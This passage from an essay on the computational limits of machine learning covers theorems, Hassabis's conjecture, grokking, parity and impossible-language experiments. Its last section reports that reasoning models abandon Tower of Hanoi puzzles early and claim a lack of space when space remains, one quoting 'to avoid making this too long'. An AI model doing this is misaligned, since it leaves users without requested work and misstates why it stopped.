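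Proving hardness for one distribution also faces a logical obstacle. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour, and their proof allows for a fast one. If the program is fast and fits within K bits, a "learner" that ignores its data and prints the program would meet Ingenia's goal at once. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but in complexity theory a problem counts as easy if a fast method exists, even an unknown one. A hardness proof therefore has to cover a large family of distributions, such as those for all the ways human minds might have turned out. The distribution of actual human behaviour could still be an easy member of that family.

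This learner is an extreme case of inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems don't prevent a learner from being very well suited to one kind of data. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a suitable bias for human-like AI. But a repaired proof would have to show that no such bias exists or that nobody could find one in a feasible time, and a theorem about learners in general doesn't show either.

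The journal that published the Ingenia theorem, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, published a version of this rebuttal in 2026.

### What evolution shows

The argument from evolution introduced in the first section is aimed at anyone who accepts both that P ≠ NP and that producing human-level language is intractable. Guerzhoy considers it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP, as some experts do, than to believe that human minds were an exponentially unlikely accident.

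Evolution succeeded at only one problem size, which already weakens this argument. Its task also differed from Ingenia's, because she has to match behaviour that already exists. Evolution had no such target, which made its task much easier, since any creature that could talk would have been an equally good example of success. Evolution also didn't learn from recorded examples of human behaviour, because there were none.

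A selection effect weakens the argument further. Only creatures with minds can ask how likely minds were to evolve, so they will always find that minds evolved on their own planet, even if this was exponentially unlikely. Guerzhoy mentions this possibility.

Children may be better evidence than evolution. A child acquires a language and much else from a few years of experience, so at least one kind of learner can become human-like from a feasible amount of data. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child starts with a brain that evolution spent billions of years shaping, and that engineers don't know how to specify that starting point. That is a good reason to think the engineering problem may be hard, but nobody has proved a theorem about how difficult it is to find the right inductive bias.

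Evolution does count against one part of the paper's claim. The abstract refers to "human(-like or -level)" cognition, but the formal problem covers only human-like cognition. A chess program that plays better than any person may choose moves that no human would consider. Those moves are failures by Ingenia's standard, although the program is above human level. Evolution reached human level without imitating humans, and the theorem doesn't address whether a machine could do the same.

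### Existing systems and the low bar

Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet the standard in their theorem. For a chatbot, the chance level is practically zero. Block's rough estimates, from the discussion of stored conversations, imply that only one in 10^15 grammatical sentences of 20 words makes sense, and a random sentence is even less likely to make sense as a reply to a particular remark. A 1,000-bit situation is a remark of about 125 characters. If ε(n) is 1/n, the chatbot has to give a human-like reply to such remarks 0.1% of the time, so even ELIZA would probably meet the standard.

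Strictly speaking, no test can settle the matter, because "non-negligible" describes what happens as situations get longer without limit. A defender of the theorem could say that chatbots do well in short exchanges but will fall to chance level in long, complicated ones, which is a reasonable prediction to test. But the theorem doesn't specify how long the situations would have to be, and because of the problem with D, it gives no reason to expect this drop at any length.

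The statement that AI systems are wrong in exponentially many situations is less damaging than it sounds. If each situation is described by 1,000 bits, there are about 10^301 possible situations. A system that made a mistake in one of every million would be wrong in about 10^295 of them, but a user would hardly ever see a mistake.

More direct evidence comes from Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They took a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and decision-making tasks. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than specialised psychological models did.

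Centaur's test was stricter than Ingenia's in one respect. If some people choose the left slot machine and others the right, a program passes Ingenia's test with either choice, because both are human-like. Centaur had to estimate how likely each choice was, given what the person had done before. But the experiments are far simpler than most of life, so Centaur's success doesn't establish that all human behaviour is learnable.

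Centaur's critics mostly object to calling it a model of human cognition. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding reported that Centaur still predicted choices well in some tasks after they removed or altered the instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers and not on understanding the task. These are serious problems for using Centaur to explain how people think. They also fit the prediction by van Rooij and colleagues that rigorous tests will reveal differences from humans. But a system can differ from people in many ways and still predict their behavior much better than chance, which the theorem was supposed to rule out.

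Van Rooij and Guest continue to argue against using AI as a shortcut in psychology in their 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* In a Radboud University news item, van Rooij says that good science is slow and that researchers can't treat AI as "a cheat code". Psychologists can take that advice whether or not the Ingenia theorem applies to people, because a model that predicts what someone will choose may not explain why.

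## How structure can make a huge space searchable

A theorem about arbitrary data can't explain why machine learning succeeds on the data people actually have. Several researchers have tried to explain this success, mostly by arguing that the world has structure a learner can use. They disagree about what the structure is, and some critics doubt that there is enough of it.

### Hassabis's conjecture

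Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer, not a quantum one.

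Hassabis looks for problems with a huge number of combinations, a clear objective, and either a lot of data or an accurate simulator, because his company's main successes use a learned model to guide a search.

Proteins are his main reason for thinking that nature suits this method. A typical protein has an estimated 10^300 possible shapes, yet it folds into the right one within milliseconds, too quickly to have gone through them all. Something about how energy varies from shape to shape must guide it. Suppose a protein has 300 bonds that can each take ten positions, and each bond contributes separately to the total energy. There are 10^300 possible shapes, but testing the ten positions of each bond in turn finds the lowest-energy shape in 3,000 tests. Real bonds affect one another, which makes the problem harder, but real proteins still fold without going through anything like 10^300 shapes.

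Demis Hassabis extends the argument from living things to mountains and planetary orbits in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, and calls the principle "survival of the stablest". Evolution, weathering and gravity have acted on these things for a very long time, and what remains is not random. A neural network may be able to learn the resulting regularities.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that something is easy to learn because it is not random. Selection can favour things because they are hard to predict. For example, a hare that zigzags is harder to catch, and the ciphers in use today are the ones that survived decades of attempts to find patterns in them.

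Hassabis names some possible exceptions. If there are no useful patterns in how large numbers factor, a learning system has nothing to learn, and factoring them may take a quantum computer. Chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences lead to unrelated outcomes, could also be difficult. He is more optimistic about fluids, because Google's video generator Veo learned from videos to produce realistic liquids. That is weak evidence, since a generated splash can look right to a viewer without accurately showing where the water would go.

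The conjecture's wording is also ambiguous. If "generated" includes what people and computers produce, encrypted messages are a counterexample, assuming secure encryption exists. Hassabis seems to exclude such artificial cases, but he hasn't defined "pattern" or "efficiently", so a defender could explain away any failure by saying there was no pattern to find. He told Fridman that he and some colleagues were considering whether such problems need a new complexity class. A precise definition of that class would make the conjecture much easier to test.

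In the lecture, Hassabis suggested that his idea might have implications for whether P = NP. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he suspected that P ≠ NP and claimed only that a lot of computation in advance can make approximately optimal answers available in polynomial time. This claim is more plausible and is compatible with all the hardness results for exact answers and worst cases.

### A rule made of small parts

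Knowing a rule's structure can greatly reduce the number of bits needed to specify it. Suppose a rule takes 100 bits as input and answers yes or no. A table for this rule has 2^100 entries, or about 10^30, which is far too many to store. Now suppose the rule consists of gates that each turn two bits into one, arranged like a knockout tournament. Every gate reduces the number of remaining bits by one, so it takes 99 gates to get from 100 bits to a single answer. A gate needs one output for each of its four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), so four bits specify it. If the learner knows the wiring, 99 × 4 = 396 bits specify the whole rule.

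There are only 2^396 such rules. With ε = δ = 0.01, the bound for finite hypothesis spaces gives

100 × (396 × ln 2 + ln 100) ≈ 28,000 examples.

If the learner doesn't know the wiring, each gate could take its inputs from any two of at most 198 earlier values. Specifying which two takes about 14 more bits per gate. This raises the bound to about 126,000 examples, which is still very small compared with 10^30.

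This structure reduces the amount of data a learner needs, but it doesn't guarantee that the computation is easy. A gate can output the parity of its two inputs or pass one of them on unchanged, so the 99 gates can compute the parity of any group of the 100 bits. The examples are more than enough to identify the group, but a learner that uses only averages would still get stuck, as it does on any long parity.

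A majority vote is much easier to learn. If the answer is "yes" whenever most of 101 random bits are 1, then any single bit predicts the answer correctly about 54% of the time. A learner can discover each bit's influence separately and then combine them. A theory of why learning works therefore has to explain both why the rules behind natural data have short descriptions and why finding only part of a rule already lets a learner predict better than chance.

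### Training as stored advice

Hassabis remarks that people who study such problems don't normally consider computation done in advance, but complexity theorists have a concept for it, called advice. An algorithm with advice receives its input plus a string of extra information that depends only on the input's length. The class P/poly contains the problems that such an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of advice. The definition doesn't limit how long the advice takes to produce.

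Fortnow proposes that the weights (parameters) of a trained network are advice in this sense. The largest models have about a trillion weights and can take in about a million tokens at once, so the amount of advice is roughly the square of the input length. Training can take months and hundreds of trillions of tokens, while the finished model answers in seconds or minutes. Ordinary programs rarely use advice, because one method usually works for inputs of any length, as with sorting a list.

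Most theorists doubt that advice makes NP-hard problems tractable, because Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Nobody has proved that advice can't do this, however. Nobody has even proved that P/poly leaves out any of the problems in nondeterministic exponential time, a class that includes problems much harder than those in NP. Still, computation in advance is probably not enough by itself, so Hassabis's argument depends on natural problems being easier than the worst case.

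Fortnow also explains what a model can do with patterns that are too hard to compute. For example, a text might give the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Such a text is easy to write, because the writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. A language model that can't factor the number can still learn that the next digits will form two odd numbers of about the right length. It can then treat the digits it can't work out as random and spread its probability over the possibilities.

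His theorem makes this precise for an extreme case. Let D be the distribution of the n-bit outputs of a cryptographic random-number generator, let U be the uniform distribution, in which all n-bit strings are equally likely, and let μ (mu) be the distribution that a model has learned. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D‖μ) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode strings from D with a code designed for μ. Suppose the model predicts the generator's outputs at least as well as uniform guessing does, so that

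KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U).

Then KL(U‖μ) is less than 1/n^c for every constant c once n is large enough, so the model must itself be almost uniform. The theorem assumes that a circuit of polynomial size can compute μ, and that μ gives every string a probability of at least 2^(−n^k) for some fixed k. Networks normally meet the second condition because their final step gives every possible token a nonzero probability.

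The proof compares two averages:

1. For each string x, let f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n. This is the number of extra bits that the model's code needs for x, compared with simply writing out its n bits.
2. Over strings from the generator, the average of f is KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U), which is at most zero by assumption.
3. Over truly random strings, the average of f is KL(U‖μ), which is never negative.
4. If these averages differed noticeably, anyone could use f to tell the generator's outputs from random strings, and the generator would not be secure.
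5. The averages must therefore be almost equal, so KL(U‖μ) is almost zero.

For example, if a generator expands a 256-bit key into a million bits, KL(D‖U) is 999,744 bits. The key determines almost everything about the output, and the model captures practically none of it. Still, nobody without the key could feasibly predict the output noticeably better than the model does.

Fortnow thinks this freedom to be uncertain is a strength. He compares machine learning to the Internet, which works well partly because its protocols don't have to guarantee delivery. In 2022 he observed that many of the benefits people expected from P = NP were arriving while encryption remained secure, a situation he calls "Optiland".

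The theorem doesn't explain how training finds a good model, and it concerns data with no usable pattern, whereas language and photographs have patterns. Fortnow also notes that good advice can exist even when learning can't find it. A small model with a secret key in its weights could decrypt messages perfectly, but finding those weights from examples would mean breaking the cipher.

### Data from a process the learner can't run

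Weights can also store information that the learner could not have computed, if the training data come from a more powerful process. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues gave a simple example in their 2021 paper *Power of data in quantum machine learning*. A quantum device encodes a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on in a quantum state, carries out a long calculation, and measures the result. Predicting the average measurement from a description of the device may be infeasible for an ordinary computer. But however complicated the calculation is, the average always has the form

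f(x) = the sum over all i and j of B_ij x_i x_j,

where the coefficients B_ij don't depend on x. With ten numbers, there are only 55 distinct products of two of them. Exact averages for 55 suitably chosen inputs therefore give 55 linear equations for the coefficients, and solving them lets an ordinary computer predict the average for any other input. Real measurements contain noise, so the learner would need more of them, but it never has to simulate the device.

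In 2022, Huang and colleagues proved a similar result about materials. A learning algorithm can efficiently predict properties of certain quantum systems in their lowest-energy state from data about other systems in the same phase. Unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised solutions, no efficient algorithm can give the same guarantee without such data. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* explains that learning works here because physical quantities tend to depend smoothly on a system's parameters, so known cases are a guide to new ones. Nobody can yet calculate the electronic structure of FeMoco, a molecule that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form living things can use. The essay suggests using quantum computers to produce training data about such molecules.

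The same essay says that a quantum system with hard-to-simulate outputs is not enough to show that classical AI cannot model everything in nature. In 2024, a Google quantum chip took minutes to perform a sampling task that would take the best classical computers 10^25 years. But its outputs looked featureless, and a second run would give a list that seems unrelated to the first, so there was no pattern that a model could have failed to predict.

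A real counterexample would need a family of quantum systems of increasing size, with a measurable quantity that a quantum computer can calculate efficiently, a quantum experiment can confirm, and a classical computer cannot calculate for typical settings of the system. Even training data might not help. According to Quantum Frontiers, Google has demonstrated a signal of this kind on a quantum device. It is not known whether anything similar occurs outside the laboratory, and the answer matters a great deal for Hassabis's conjecture.

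### Deep learning as program synthesis

Many researchers at leading AI companies apparently think that the structure networks find consists of programs. In their view, deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is a tractable form of program synthesis. It searches for a simple program, built from small reusable parts, that explains the data.

The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, Solomonoff induction does worse than that program by at most about 1,000 bits in total, however much data there is. No computer can carry it out exactly, and even restricted versions take exponential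 time.

One argument for the program view starts from how hard arbitrary functions are to represent. In 1989, Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that approximating every smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε takes a number of parameters on the order of at least ε^(−d/r), where r measures how smooth the functions are. The theorem covers any method whose parameters vary continuously with the function. If ε = 0.1 and r = 2, and we ignore constant factors, a function of two inputs needs about 10 parameters, but a function of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image needs about 10^392. Networks handle images with far fewer, so the functions they learn must belong to a very special subset.

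Functions with short programs are a good candidate for that subset. A neural network of polynomial size can compute anything that a circuit of polynomial size can. Deep networks can also compactly represent some functions that shallow ones cannot, and these functions tend to be built up step by step, as programs are. This doesn't prove that natural functions have the same kind of structure, but researchers have found more direct evidence in the recognisable algorithms inside some trained networks.

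The main gap in the theory is known as the search problem. Nobody has fully explained how gradient descent, which makes only small local changes, finds good programs so much faster than Solomonoff induction could. One speculative answer is that networks computing related programs are near each other, and that simple programs lie on the way to more complicated ones. Gradient descent could then build a program piece by piece.

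It isn't clear what counts as a program inside a network. If you smoothly change the parameters of a network that uses one method until it uses another, there may be no particular moment at which the method changes. A theory of learned programs needs a way to distinguish one program from another, or a good reason for not needing one.

Long parities have very short programs, but ordinary training on final answers doesn't find them. The program view is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't yet explain which short programs training can reach.

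Critics have raised two other objections. The first is that the name "program synthesis" is confusing. It already refers to a research field established decades ago, in which one of the basic techniques is to enumerate programs by brute force, and supporters of the new view mean something close to the opposite. The second is that the claim may be too obvious to be interesting, since a network with a limited number of weights would hardly learn the most complicated solution first or avoid sharing intermediate results. One critic expected networks to be about as modular as living things, with many separate parts but also many messy connections between them, and to find fairly simple solutions instead of the simplest. Supporters reply that many people still regard networks as shallow pattern-matchers, so the claim is worth making explicitly.

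### Programs that happen to work

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of Wolfram Research, accepts that training finds programs but doubts that they usually have a simple structure. His *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) replaces neural networks with much simpler systems. In one, each cell in a grid follows one of two rules for turning black or white. Training changes the rule of one randomly chosen cell at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

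The goal in one experiment was a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. Training achieved this repeatedly, usually with a complicated arrangement that had no obvious logic. Putting a single copy of the second rule in the right place would also have worked, but training normally didn't find this simple solution. A similar system learned to approximate a simple numerical function after 50,000 changes.

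Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, instead of making bricks to fit. Training has plenty of material to use because even simple programs can behave in very complicated ways. He argues that in most successful applications, many different programs do more or less the right thing.

This would help to explain why the size of a space matters so little. If one program in a billion works, a random search needs about a billion attempts on average, whether the space contains 10^20 programs or 10^301,030. A learner that searches this way can also generalise. A family of results called PAC-Bayes bounds uses the share of programs that fit the data instead of the number of programs in the space. If that share is one in a billion, a program chosen at random from those that fit will usually be about 99% accurate after a few thousand examples. Gradient descent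 doesn't choose at random, so this is only a rough guide to real networks.

Wolfram also expects training to fail when a task requires a particular irreducible computation, meaning one whose result can only be found by carrying out every step. Many tasks in mathematics and exact science are of this kind, and approximately right programs are not good enough for them. Fortnow points to a way around this. A network has only about a hundred layers, but a model that can write down intermediate steps or run its own code can carry out much longer calculations. The model then needs to have learned which calculation to perform, and the computer can do the steps.

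Wolfram's experiments are weaker evidence that trained networks have no simple explanation. His systems were small, and most learned by random changes instead of gradient descent. A picture that looks complicated may have a simple description that nobody has found. Wolfram says that irreducible systems always contain pockets of regularity, although he doubts that these will be the parts people want to understand.

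### Systems that may be too complex to model

The strongest opposition to Hassabis comes from people who think living things, weather and conversation lack the kind of structure a model needs. Landgrebe and Smith (2021) argue in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* that nobody can engineer a machine with even the intelligence of an insect, because such a machine would have to cope with complex systems.

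They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a car engine or the solar system, which a fixed set of variables describes almost exactly. In a complex system, the variables themselves change, as when a child learns to swim or a language acquires new words. Complex systems also behave differently in different contexts, as when a housefly becomes erratic after getting stuck behind a window. They are also non-ergodic, meaning that watching them for longer doesn't reveal a stable distribution of behaviour. For example, the patterns children form in a playground can change at any moment, for many reasons.

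Landgrebe and Smith conclude that training data from such systems are never representative. Their example is a self-driving car that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. They also conclude that machines cannot learn to hold real conversations and that trained models "do not generalise" to cases that are rare or absent in their data.

The conclusion about conversation looked much weaker a year later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The claim about generalisation is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4's success on combinations of skills that were probably absent from its training text. But the underlying concern is legitimate, because the guarantees of learning theory assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and in a changing world they often don't. A model may or may not fail when the guarantees no longer apply,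 so the concern justifies testing and caution but doesn't prove impossibility.

The argument about changing variables is weaker than it looks. A car's camera has the same number of pixels whatever is in front of it, so a flock of birds only produces a new combination of values for the same variables. The car may still handle that combination badly, but that is a problem of generalisation.

Landgrebe and Smith also point out that errors in models of complex systems grow exponentially. This matters less when a machine can take new measurements often. If an error of one centimetre doubles every second, it reaches about ten metres after ten seconds. A car that measures its surroundings to within a centimetre ten times a second keeps the error to about 1.07 centimetres. Long-range forecasts can't be corrected this way, because the future can't be measured in advance.

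In a 2023 book, Landgrebe and Smith extended their argument to human-level AI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they confuse the claim that no currently known mathematics can fully model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics ever could. Alan Turing proved a claim of the second kind when he showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book and notes that a textbook it relies on describes complex systems as algorithmic.

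He also questions whether a machine needs a complete model. People drive, talk and respond to emergencies with very incomplete knowledge of the world, and they make mistakes. A self-driving car can improve on human drivers without a mathematical guarantee of safety, as long as it causes fewer serious accidents overall, even if some are of a kind people would have avoided.

This is close to what Hassabis claims for his own systems, whose answers only have to be good enough to use. Rapaport is less optimistic about statistics alone. He thinks language models only appear to understand, and that human-level AI will probably need machine learning together with explicitly programmed reasoning and common sense.

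## Experiments on whether networks learn rules or frequencies

Nobody knows the exact rule behind a conversation or a photograph, so it is hard to tell whether a network has learned it. Researchers can instead choose a small task whose rule they know, keep some cases out of the training data, and check whether the network gets them right. Sometimes they can also work out how the network does it.

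### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which is 7 past a full turn, so the answer is 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found with tasks like this that a network can start to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Their small transformer received each number as an arbitrary symbol rather than as digits. In one run on division modulo 97, it got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps of gradient descent. Its accuracy on other examples barely improved until about step 100,000, then rose to almost 100% by about step 1,000,000. This delayed generalisation is now known as grokking.

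Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer computes when it adds numbers modulo 113. They trained it on a random 30% of the sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the unseen sums right too.

Stored frequencies can't explain this. In the full table, each first number occurs exactly once with every possible answer, so either number alone gives no information about the sum. A lookup table that ignored the order of the numbers could answer about 30% of the unseen sums, because it would have stored the same pair in reverse (20 + 100 for 100 + 20, for example), but it would have to guess the rest.

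The network places the numbers on circles instead. For 100 + 20, the calculation goes like this:

1. *Turn each number into a position.* On one circle, every increase of 1 moves the position 14 hours around the clock. The number 100 lands on hour 44, because 14 × 100 = 1,400 is 44 more than a multiple of 113. That is an angle of about 140°. The number 20 lands on hour 54, at about 172°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and −0.990 and 0.139 for 20.
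2. *Add the angles.* The network does this with the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives 0.760 − 0.089 = 0.67. A similar formula gives a sine of −0.74. These are the coordinates of hour 98, which is 44 + 54.
3. *Score every possible answer.* The score is the cosine of the angle between hour 98 and the position of the answer. The number 7 lands on hour 98 as well, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.
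4. *Add up the scores from several circles.* One circle isn't enough, because 15 lands on hour 97 and scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, on which an increase of 1 moves the position by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 hours. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five circles made the network's predictions much worse, while deleting everything except the five circles reduced its prediction error by 70%.

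They also tracked the circles during training. In the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000 it built up the circles, while its performance on unseen sums stayed flat. Then the memorised answers faded and its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the parameters, drove this change. The circles need smaller parameters than the memorised answers do, and without weight decay or something similar, these networks never generalised. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why memorising comes first. It proves that early in training, networks that treat the numbers as interchangeable symbols cannot do well on this task without seeing a fixed fraction of all the sums. Later in training, far fewer sums can be enough.

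Later work found that small networks use related methods for other tasks. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so a network can multiply by adding exponents, as in 3^5 × 3^7 = 3^12. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer does this. Earlier researchers had missed it because they looked for the circles of ordinary addition and found a mix of all frequencies. This result is a reason for caution about Wolfram's view that trained systems usually lack a simple structure, since the structure may appear only under the right description. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the circles in an image generator that had learned to add from pictures.

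These experiments refute the general claim that gradient descent can produce only stored frequencies. They are much weaker evidence about large language models, which learn many tasks at once from messy text. Even on small tasks, networks do not always learn the rule. Power and colleagues trained a network on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and it never generalised, even when the training set contained 95% of the cases.

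### Hidden progress on parity

The theorems on parity left open how ordinary networks would handle it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) tested networks on sparse parity, in which only k of the n input bits matter. A variety of networks learned the rule. On small problems they needed about n^O(k) steps, close to the lower bound for any learner that uses only averages.

If the number of training steps is proportional to n^k, where n is the number of input bits and k is the number that matter, going from 50 bits to 100 multiplies the steps by 8 when k is 3 and by 64 when k is 6. So networks can learn parities of a few bits, but these results give no reason to expect them to learn a parity of 150 bits out of 300.

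The networks' accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. Barak and colleagues showed that the jump came from gradual progress during training, although it looks like a lucky result of blind search. The relevant bits have a slightly stronger effect on the gradient than the others, and training amplifies this difference long before accuracy improves. As a rough comparison, a steady push one thousandth as strong as the random noise in each step adds up to match the accumulated noise after about a million steps, because the random pushes mostly cancel.

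A model that scores no better than chance may therefore have made substantial progress toward learning a rule. In both experiments, however, researchers could detect this progress only because they knew which rule to look for. Knowing that is much harder with a large model and an unfamiliar task.

### Impossible languages

Linguists have proposed a different test, which is whether language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. An impossible language is one that many linguists think people could not learn in the normal way, such as a language that marks a plural verb by putting a special word exactly four words after it. No known human language does this. Noam Chomsky and others claimed that models would learn both kinds just as easily, which would mean that models lack the inductive bias that helps children learn to speak.

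*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) tested the claim by training small GPT-2 models on altered English text. Some of these impossible languages had randomly shuffled words, while others had rules that depended on counting words. GPT-2 had more difficulty learning the impossible languages than English.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports GPT-2's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, for English and two altered versions of it. One version reversed the text, and the other added a negation depending on whether the number of words was odd or even. The loss was 0.83 for English, 1.63 for the odd-even rule and 1.81 for reversed text. A loss of 0.83 is about as much uncertainty as a choice between 2.3 equally likely words, and 1.81 is equivalent to about 6.1 words.

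The reversed-text result is the more interesting one because reversing a text destroys no information. An ideal predictor would do equally well in both directions, so the difference must come from the learner or from too little training. Too little training is plausible, since each run lasted only about 140 to 170 steps, judging by the reported figures.

Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same line of research. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the harder ones were simply more complex or random. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages, and its models often did better on the impossible version. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between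 possible and impossible* (2025) proposes using pairs of languages that differ as little as possible to help separate unnaturalness from randomness.

I think the critics are right that GPT-2's preferences match human ones only loosely, but this has limited bearing on the dispute over statistics. A model that learns to put a marker four words after the verb has learned a rule, even if no human language uses it. The experiments therefore measure whether models share human biases, which is a separate question from whether they learn rules.

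### Multiplying longer numbers

Another way to test whether a model has learned a rule is to make a problem bigger until the model fails. A general method, like the one in Levesque's pamphlet, still works on longer numbers, while a system that relies on familiar examples should fail when none of them apply.

Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, applied this test to GPT-4 and older models, using multiplication, a logic puzzle and an optimisation problem. They attributed much of the models' partial success to surface patterns. For instance, the last digit of 7,869 × 4,357 has to be 3, because 9 × 7 = 63. Rounding to 8,000 × 4,400 gives roughly 35 million, which reveals the first digit. The middle digits are harder because they depend on nearly all the others. Dziri and colleagues also showed mathematically how errors accumulate when a calculation takes many steps.

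Raju and Netrapalli (2026) think, in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, that most of the failures come from accumulated errors. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. In one task, the models multiplied 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. They propose that a transformer's attention gives a little weight to the wrong digits each time, and that these errors build up until they change the output.

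Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. A model can therefore look as if it has hit a wall although the noise rate hasn't changed.

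The formula fitted nearly all their data well, but that alone isn't strong evidence for the explanation. Many processes produce a curve that stays flat and then drops, and a version with a different assumption about how errors add up fitted about as well. An experiment with prompts is more convincing. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The new prompt didn't change Flash's parameters, so at least some of its earlier errors came from losing track of digits.

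The one clear exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where its results didn't fit the formula at all until the prompt prescribed a particular method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it could carry out a general rule for addition but didn't consistently use one.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known test of this kind, by a team at Apple, uses the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold discs along the way. The player may move only one disc at a time and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The rule for solving the puzzle is short, but n discs require 2^n − 1 moves.

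Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models that write out a long chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers for each model and puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five discs, but the models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight discs and eventually fell to near zero. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles became too hard for them. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

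Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. Others objected that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out a very long answer. The table shows how quickly the answer grows, assuming 10 tokens per move, and the probability of a perfect solution if each move has the same independent chance of being right.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Success if 99.5% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
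| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

### Running out of room, or giving up

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that models with an output limit of 64,000 tokens cannot list the moves for 13 or more discs. But ten discs take only about 10,000 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before they reached the limit. He suggested that they chose to stop early, and quoted output in which one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

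Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often models abandon a task, citing a lack of space as the reason. They tested six models on puzzles with up to 12 discs, all small enough to fit within the limits, and used a panel of language models to identify such answers.

| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
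| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

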